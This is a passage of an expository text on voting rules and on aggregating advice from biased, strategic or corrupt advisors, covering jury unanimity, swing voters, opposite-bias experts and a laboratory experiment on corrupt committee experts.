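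Suppose the five honest advisors in the running example form a jury. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, and the jury convicts only if all five vote guilty. If one juror's evidence points to innocence, that juror's vote matters only when the other four all vote guilty. If those four are following their evidence, four pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, so the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one should therefore vote guilty.

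If every juror reasoned this way, all five would vote guilty whatever their evidence, and nobody could learn anything from a guilty vote. Each juror would then have reason to follow their own evidence again. The two considerations balance when jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty 58% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
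| Majority, jurors follow their evidence | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Unanimity, jurors follow their evidence | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors | 17.8% | 48.8% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than a majority vote, even though people usually defend unanimity as a protection for the innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) prove this in *Convicting the Innocent*, along with the result that a larger jury may convict more innocent people under unanimity. In one example, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 14.1% with three jurors to 20.7% with twelve.

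The result depends heavily on how jurors weigh convicting the innocent against acquitting the guilty. If jurors want to be 90% sure before convicting, those with evidence of innocence vote guilty only 5% of the time, and the five-person jury convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds conditions under which sincere voting is rational again and unanimity is the best rule.

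Real people vote this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six faced a similar problem under majority or unanimity rule. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted the groups' decisions.

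### The best quota for naive and strategic voters

A majority vote avoids the problem in the running example. One member's vote decides the result only when the other four split 2–2, and an even split favours neither answer, so members do best to follow their own evidence. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) prove that no member can gain by departing from their own evidence while the others follow theirs, provided that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, mistakes in either direction are equally bad, each member is as good at recognising one answer as the other, and the rule treats both answers alike. This holds even if some members are more competent than others.

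Members may still gain by changing their votes together. Suppose one member of a three-person committee is always right and the other two are each right two-thirds of the time. If all three vote sincerely, the majority is right 88.9% of the time. If one of the weaker members always votes yes instead, accuracy falls to 83.3%. But if one always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides alone, so the committee is always right. This is dangerous if the expert may be compromised.

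Someone choosing a voting rule may not know whether the members will vote strategically. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that this often doesn't matter for rules of the form "yes wins if it gets at least q votes", because the quota q that works best when everyone votes sincerely also works best when some or all of the members vote strategically. Strategic voting may still change how accurate the committee is.

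In one of the paper's examples, yes is 60% likely to be correct beforehand, two members are right 65% of the time and three are right 80%. The best quota is three out of five in every case. If everyone votes sincerely under this quota, the committee is right 89.0% of the time. If the two weaker members cancel each other out, accuracy rises to 89.6%. The best weighted vote, which gives each of them half a vote, reaches 90.2%. The committee can match this without formal weights if the weaker members vote when they favour yes and abstain when they favour no, because abstaining works like casting half a vote.

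The theorem assumes that all members share an aim, so it doesn't cover a captured member. It can also fail when members have different degrees of confidence. In a two-person example from the paper, one member sometimes gets only a weak hint of yes. If that member always votes yes on the hint, requiring two yes votes is better than requiring one (80.2% against 78.1%). If the member votes strategically, requiring one is better (81.9% against 80.2%), because the member can ignore the hint when a single yes would decide the outcome.

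### Cancelling out an adversary

Honest members can also use their votes to offset a colleague they know to be biased. Suppose a three-person committee has one expert who is always right, one member who has taken a bribe to vote yes, and one who knows nothing about the question. If the uninformed member abstains, the committee is right when the answer is yes and ties when it is no. If both answers are equally likely and a coin flip breaks ties, the committee is right 75% of the time. If the uninformed member always votes no, that vote cancels the bribed one, and the expert's vote makes the committee right every time.

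This works only if the uninformed member knows which vote the bribe is for. If yes and no are equally likely, the group decides correctly 75% of the time whether the uninformed member always votes no or abstains.

Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, study a large electorate in which some voters want the right candidate, a slightly smaller group of adversaries wants the wrong one, and partisans support one candidate regardless. Some voters in the first two groups know which candidate is right. An uninformed voter who wants the right candidate has reason to abstain when otherwise indifferent, because their vote is most likely to matter when it cancels an informed one. This effect, called the swing voter's curse, doesn't apply to uninformed adversaries, who do better by voting.

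In one of Kim and Fey's examples, 35% of voters are honest and want the right candidate, 34% are adversaries who want the wrong one, and the rest are partisans, with 30% always supporting candidate 0 and 1% always supporting candidate 1. One in ten of the non-partisans knows which candidate is right. In one equilibrium, the uninformed adversaries all vote for candidate 1, which slightly more than offsets candidate 0's lead among partisans. About 5% of the uninformed honest voters then vote for candidate 0 to cancel the difference, and the other uninformed honest voters abstain. The informed voters therefore decide the election, and slightly more of them are honest than adversarial.

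When candidate 1 is right, candidate 1 wins with 50.07% of the votes, although 64% of the electorate would prefer candidate 0. Kim and Fey count this as a failure because the majority doesn't get what it wants, and they show that up to two-thirds of voters can be dissatisfied. But a decision maker who wants the truth would count it as a success, because the honest voters have offset the votes of both the partisans and the adversaries. This result needs voters who know the size of each group, and it needs a large electorate, because one unexpected vote would upset the balance on a panel of five.

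*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) tested a version with partisans but no adversaries of this kind. Participants adjusted their votes in the predicted direction, though not fully, and the overall results were close to the theory's predictions.

### Advisors with opposite biases

Many advisors have no vote and influence a decision only through what they say. If they only partly share the decision maker's aims, the decision maker has to work out when to believe them.

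Suppose the value of a project is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a minister wants to approve it if the value is above 50. Two advisors know the value. One would approve the project above 30, and the other only above 70. The minister can also pay for a study that reveals the value.

If the enthusiast says no, the value must be below 30, so the minister can safely reject the project. If the enthusiast says yes, which happens 70% of the time, the minister needs the study. Adding a second enthusiast who would approve above 20 wouldn't help, because the second would recommend every project the first does. But if the minister adds the sceptic instead, the enthusiast and the sceptic disagree only when the value is between 30 and 70, so the minister needs the study only 40% of the time. Neither advisor can gain by lying, since disagreement leads to the study, which leads to the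 right decision.

Two advisors with opposite biases can reveal more than a single advisor or two advisors with the same bias. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) describes a 2001 model by Krishna and Morgan in which two experts speak publicly, one after the other, and how much they reveal also depends on whether their biases are aligned or opposed. The committee in Plott and Llewellyn's experiment could see through its two experts because it knew their biases and anticipated how each would distort the facts.

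When a decision has several parts, advisors may be biased about different parts. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) cites Battaglini's 2002 result that biased experts can reveal everything if they are perfectly informed and the decision has more than one dimension. For example, a minister might be choosing the size and location of a hospital. One expert wants it too large but has no bias about its location, while the other wants it too far north but has no bias about its size. The minister can use compartmentalised aggregation, dividing the questions according to the experts' motives instead of their skills. If the minister asks the first expert only about location and the second only about size, neither has a reason to lie.

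Advisors may also coordinate their lies. If five experts all know the truth and a platform recommends whatever most of them report, it takes three liars to change the recommendation. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Resilient Information Aggregation*, study how such a platform, which they call a mediator, should turn experts' messages into recommendations. They look for the rule that is best for the user, provided that the user has good reason to follow the recommendation and no group of experts has an incentive to deviate together. They give efficient algorithms for finding such rules. In their model, every expert observes the truth, so the mediator doesn't have to deal with honest mistakes.

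### When the biases are hidden

Lahr and Winkelmann consider a decision maker who doesn't know which advisors are partisans. Honest advisors have evidence of varying strength, and it would help to give more weight to those with strong evidence. But partisans can claim to have strong evidence too.

Suppose a fifth of honest advisors have strong evidence, which is right 95% of the time, and the rest have weak evidence, which is right 60% of the time. Partisans are equally likely to favour yes or no, and they always claim to have strong evidence. If a tenth of all advisors are partisans, advisors who claim strong evidence are right only 79% of the time. If three-tenths are partisans, that falls to 64%.

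The best response is to cap the weight of the most confident claims while taking more modest ones at face value. Once partisans make up more than about 41% of the advisors in this example, a claim of strong evidence deserves no more weight than a claim of weak evidence. The decision maker can then do no better than count the advisors on each side, even though some advisors know much more than others. Lahr and Winkelmann prove that this happens in general when there are enough partisans.

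### Dismissing the loyal advisor

In the model by Migrow and colleagues, a leader who knows each advisor's bias can consult a loyal advisor with a small bias, an expert with a larger one, or both. They find that the leader may dismiss the loyal advisor so that the expert will report honestly.

The leader tries to choose a number close to an unknown x between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between them. We can think of x as the share of the public that would benefit from a policy. The leader and the expert each get a signal that is like asking one random member of the public whether they would benefit, where the answer is yes with probability x. The loyal advisor gets the same kind of signal, but it is less reliable because it is sometimes reversed. Each advisor wants the leader to choose a number that is higher than x by that advisor's bias.

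With k reliable signals, of which j are yes, the leader's best estimate is (j+1)/(k+2). If the leader consults only the expert, there are two signals, and changing one from no to yes raises the estimate by 0.25. Suppose the expert has a bias of 0.12 and gets a no. Telling the truth leaves the estimate 0.12 below what the expert wants on average. Lying would raise the estimate by 0.25, leaving it 0.13 too high. The expert therefore tells the truth, because lying would leave the estimate further from what the expert wants.

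A third signal makes each report less influential. If the loyal advisor's signal were as reliable as the others, a lie by the expert would raise the estimate by only 0.20. The estimate would then be 0.08 higher than the expert wants, whereas the truth would leave it 0.12 lower, so the expert would lie. With k equally reliable signals, advisors tell the truth only if their bias is at most 1/(2(k+2)), which is 0.125 for two signals and 0.1 for three.

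Suppose the loyal advisor's signal is reversed one time in five, the loyal advisor's bias is below 0.053, and consulting people costs almost nothing. The leader's best choice then depends on the expert's bias:

| Expert's bias | Whom to consult | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.117 | Both | 0.039 |
| 0.117 to 0.125 | The expert alone | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | The loyal advisor alone | 0.051 |

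In the middle range, the leader can get the truth from either advisor alone but not from both together, and consults only the expert, whose information is worth more. Above 0.125, the expert would lie even when consulted alone, so the leader consults the loyal advisor instead. With no advisor, the error would be 0.056.

Good's theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that consulting one advisor doesn't change what the others report. Migrow and colleagues conjecture that extra advisors would have the opposite effect if the advisors competed for a good reputation, since the leader could check their reports against each other.

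The range in which the leader should consult only the expert is narrow here. It narrows further if the loyal advisor can tell the truth some of the time and send an uninformative report otherwise, because the leader can then keep both advisors up to a higher level of expert bias. The same pattern appears when the advisors' signals can take any value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the loyal advisor has a bias of 0.05. The leader consults both advisors until the expert's bias reaches about 0.113, the expert alone up to 0.12, and the loyal advisor alone after that. The expert's advice is still informative beyond 0.12, but it is too vague to be a better choice than the loyal advisor's.

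A leader who doesn't know the expert's bias has more reason to keep both advisors. The expert may be as well aligned as the loyal advisor, and a greater chance of this can lead a leader who had consulted only the expert to add the loyal advisor. With both advisors, the leader no longer hears the truth from an expert with a large bias, but gets a second honest report if the expert's bias is small.

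Migrow and colleagues apply the model to political appointments. Barack Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, despite their differences over Iraq. Jimmy Carter distrusted Washington and relied on aides from Georgia with no experience of national politics. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since presidents have many other reasons for their appointments.

### An experiment with corrupt experts

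In *Corruption in Committees*, Morton and Tyran (2014) tested how people vote when an expert on their committee may be corrupt. At the University of Copenhagen, they put 162 participants into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, a prize was in either a red or a blue box, and each person got a private hint about which one. They could vote for a box or abstain, and a random draw settled ties. Everyone in the group gained 30 points if the group chose correctly and lost 70 if it didn't.

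In the main sessions, one person in each group of three was an expert with a better hint. In some sessions, the expert's hint was right 90% of the time and the others' hints 65%. With an honest expert, the group would do best if the other two abstained, because the expert alone would be right 90% of the time and a vote of all three 83%. In other sessions, the expert's hint was right 83% of the time and the others' 79%. With an honest expert, the group would then do best if everyone voted, because the vote would be right 90% of the time and the expert alone 83%.

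The experts were honest for the first 30 rounds. In the last 30, there was a 10% or 35% chance that the expert was corrupt and had to vote for a randomly assigned colour. The others knew this chance, but not whether the expert was corrupt in a given round or which colour a corrupt expert would favour. The table compares the last 15 rounds of each half:

| Accuracy of hints (expert, others) | Chance of corruption in second half | Non-experts who abstained | Groups that were right |
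|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65% | 10% | 96%, then 99% | 89%, then 87% |
| 90%, 65% | 35% | 87%, then 75% | 86%, then 75% |
| 83%, 79% | 10% | 57%, then 47% | 78%, then 85% |
| 83%, 79% | 35% | 26%, then 18% | 85%, then 84% |

In three of the four sessions, non-experts deferred less when the expert might be corrupt. In the third session, this seems to have helped, because too many non-experts had been abstaining. When more of them voted, the groups' accuracy rose by seven points even though some experts were now corrupt. Six of the eight groups improved and one got worse. But the average gain isn't statistically significant, and because the rounds with only honest experts always came first, some of the gain may come from practice.

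Accuracy fell most clearly in the second session, by 11 points. More voting could hardly have prevented this, because with a 35% chance of corruption and hints that differed so much in quality, a group in which everyone votes is right 77% of the time and an expert deciding alone is right 76%. When the non-experts were nearly as well informed as the expert, the same chance of corruption lowered accuracy by only one point. The harm a corrupt expert does to a committee therefore depends on how much the other members know, as well as on how common corruption is.

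People deferred to experts far more than the difference in knowledge justified. Non-experts whose hints were right 79% of the time abstained in 44% of cases when an honest expert's hints were right 83% of the time, but in 7% of cases when all three members had hints that were right 79% of the time. In the same game with honest experts, 57% abstained in one session and 26% in another, a much bigger difference than the threat of corruption made.

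Morton and Tyran also tested groups with two experts and one non-expert, in which each expert had a 10% chance of being corrupt. The non-experts' abstention rate fell from 53% to 36%, and accuracy fell from 85% to 73%. Corrupt votes alone can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Only 15% of the groups' decisions involved a corrupt expert, and if everyone had voted according to their hints, accuracy would have fallen by only about two percentage points.

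The experiment fixed the chance of corruption in advance, but a real briber would consider how much influence the expert has. If the two non-experts always abstain, bribing the expert raises the briber's chance of getting the preferred colour from 50% to 100%. If they vote and are each right 79% of the time, the bribe raises it to only 67%. Morton and Tyran suggest that greater participation could therefore reduce corruption itself, because a briber gains less from bribing an expert who has less influence on the outcome.
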